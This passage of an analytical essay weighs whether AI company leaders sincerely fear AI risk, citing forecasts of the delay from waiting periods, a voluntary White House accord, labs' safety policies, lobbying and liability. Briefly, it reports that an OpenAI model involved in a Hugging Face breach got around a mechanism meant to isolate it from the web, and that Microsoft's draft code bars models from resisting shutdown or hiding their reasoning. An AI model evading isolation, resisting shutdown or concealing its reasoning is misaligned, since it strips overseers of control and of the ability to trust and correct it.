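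| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research, by Lifland | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work, by Lifland | Delay to superintelligence, by Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60–90 for Lifland) | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

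Both sets of forecasts come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Gould and Bostock explain that a wait causes little delay because researchers keep using the best model they already have, which is only slightly behind. They point out that Amodei's September essay hoped for an extra year or two. If they are right, neither Anthropic's voluntary wait nor the longer one he wants in law would add nearly that much time.

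The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he wrote that a 14-day wait was like slowing to 85 km/h.

### Are the labs still racing?

OpenAI has announced less than Anthropic. It committed to embedded evaluators and new safety requirements, and in August it disclosed that the model behind the Hugging Face breach had got around a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. The disclosure was useful to other labs, but OpenAI would have found it hard to keep the incident quiet because the victim was another company. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wrote that safety problems had also slowed OpenAI by about six weeks this autumn. If so, the delay may have been unavoidable, which would make it weak evidence of what OpenAI's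 leader believes.

Both labs are still trying to build more capable models than anyone else. Umoh wrote in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that a warning must at some point change what a company does. Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told Mills that the top companies should stop using their vast computing power to improve models, which would force a slowdown. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but argues that its efforts to stay ahead push others to race too. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

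The commenter who mentioned OpenAI's delay also defended Anthropic with illustrative numbers. If AI has an 80% chance of turning out well when Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance when somebody else does, he argued, Anthropic would be making a bad bet if it stopped alone. A sincere person could keep racing for this reason. But Altman and Musk could make the same calculation with their own labs as the careful ones, and they can't all be right. Someone who wanted only to win would also keep racing, so a lab's decision to race is weak evidence of whether its leader is sincere.

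### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September is weaker evidence still. Huang, Pichai, Zuckerberg, Musk and Amodei signed it, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. It asks developers of frontier models for four things:

- internal controls that track dangerous abilities, test alignment and block cyberattacks;
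- a dedicated team to manage those controls;
- an outside auditor to check that they work;
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the team and read the auditor's reports.

The signatories were already doing several of these things. Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that the accord is one page long and sets no penalties or timeline. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

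Almost any leader would have signed the voluntary accord, whatever he thought of the danger. Amodei could present it as a step towards his plan, and Huang could present it as proof that companies don't need new laws. It may also give Congress a reason to delay legislation, which would suit a company that opposes regulation.

Drafting the accord mostly matched Zuckerberg's words. The text makes every company responsible for its own technology, which he had argued for. But he had also told NBC that industrywide coordination was unnecessary, and under the accord the companies' representatives will meet regularly to set safety standards. He seems to object more to coordination that limits speed than to coordination in general.

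Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign, although Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch. Their reasons are unclear. Compliance costs are an unlikely explanation, since the accord has no penalties, and companies that aren't mainly AI labs could join, as Nvidia did. One guess is that Nadella disliked a text that a few rivals had shaped, since he had complained two weeks earlier about leaving control to "a handful of entities". Neither signing nor declining to sign shows much about what a leader believed.

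### Codes and safety policies

By then, Microsoft had published its own draft rules, which bar its in-house models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026). The 37-page draft is meant to guide models from 2027 onwards (*Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, Revell, 2026).

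The draft code's subject matter is revealing, because a company worried only about bad publicity would have less reason to write about models that resist shutdown. But a draft requires little sacrifice until it stops Microsoft from releasing something. Customers also want software they can switch off, so the code would make commercial sense even to a leader who wasn't afraid of AI. Suleyman went further by saying that the top labs should coordinate on safety, which would mean disclosing to third parties how capable their models are (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief*). Such disclosure would be a more convincing signal than a code, because the lab would be giving up secrets.

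Most of the companies also have policies on what they will do if a model becomes too dangerous, and many published them after the promises made in Seoul in 2024. Meta's policy of February 2025 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but not loss of control, which fits Zuckerberg's views. Amazon's, from the same month, covered AI that automates AI research. Jassy hardly mentions that danger in public, but the policy suggests that people at Amazon take it seriously.

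A company can rewrite its own policy when the policy becomes hard to keep. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise not to train a more capable model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that stopping alone would achieve little while competitors carried on. This is some of the strongest evidence against Anthropic, because it gave up a demanding commitment just as the commitment was likely to start affecting its decisions. The November delay partly offsets this evidence. Anthropic held back a training run because its security and alignment weren't yet good enough, which is roughly what the old promise would have required.

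### Lobbying and elections

Meta reported to Congress that it spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, the latest full year available. Nvidia reported about $5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. These totals are a poor guide to anyone's views on AI risk, because Meta also lobbies on privacy and children's safety, and companies disclose which bills they lobbied on but not which side they took.

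In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The donation matches Amodei's words, but it equals only about 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, and a company that wanted rules to burden its competitors might have made it too. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. That position is harder to explain as an attempt to keep out competitors, because a company with only that aim would probably prefer one national rulebook to fifty state ones.

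OpenAI's record is more mixed. Brockman, its president, and his wife helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. The group has campaigned against Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety law. Brockman gave the money personally, and the group says it wants national rules instead of differing state laws, which is close to what OpenAI has asked for. Still, his funding of the group makes OpenAI's support for binding rules less convincing.

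Meta has put tens of millions of dollars into groups that support state politicians friendly to the AI industry. This spending is consistent with Zuckerberg's opposition to new rules and with his company's interests.

Leaders can also gain or lose political favour. Amodei's warnings brought an attack from President Trump, so he had something to lose by making them. Huang's reassurance agreed with the president's policy. Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*, reports that when Huang resigned in November over allegations about his private life, Trump publicly called for his return, and Nvidia's board reinstated him the next day. The episode shows how valuable the president's goodwill can be to a chief executive, though it wasn't about AI risk and Huang had been dismissing the danger long before it.

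### How could a calm leader show that he means it?

Building AI quickly doesn't show that a leader thinks it is safe, because a leader who feared it but wanted to win would do the same. Meta's delay of its Muse agent doesn't show what Zuckerberg believes either. The delay lasted several months, longer than Anthropic's has so far, and must have hurt Meta somewhat. But an insecure agent would have driven away customers and attracted lawsuits, so he had good reason to wait whether or not he feared a catastrophe.

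A warranty would be a better signal of what leaders believe. A manufacturer that promises to replace any fridge that breaks within ten years loses little if its fridges are reliable and a lot if they aren't. Similarly, Zuckerberg or Huang could offer to pay for serious harm that their companies' AI products cause, even when nobody can prove negligence. The offer would cost them little if they are right to be calm about AI risk. It couldn't test anyone's beliefs about extinction, because it would work only for disasters that leave a company able to pay and people able to claim.

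Amodei hasn't gone that far either. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, he opposes weakening existing liability at all and says obeying a new safety law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. But he would make AI companies pay only when they fail to take reasonable care. If he believes the right choices can make the risks "very small", he could also afford to promise more than that.
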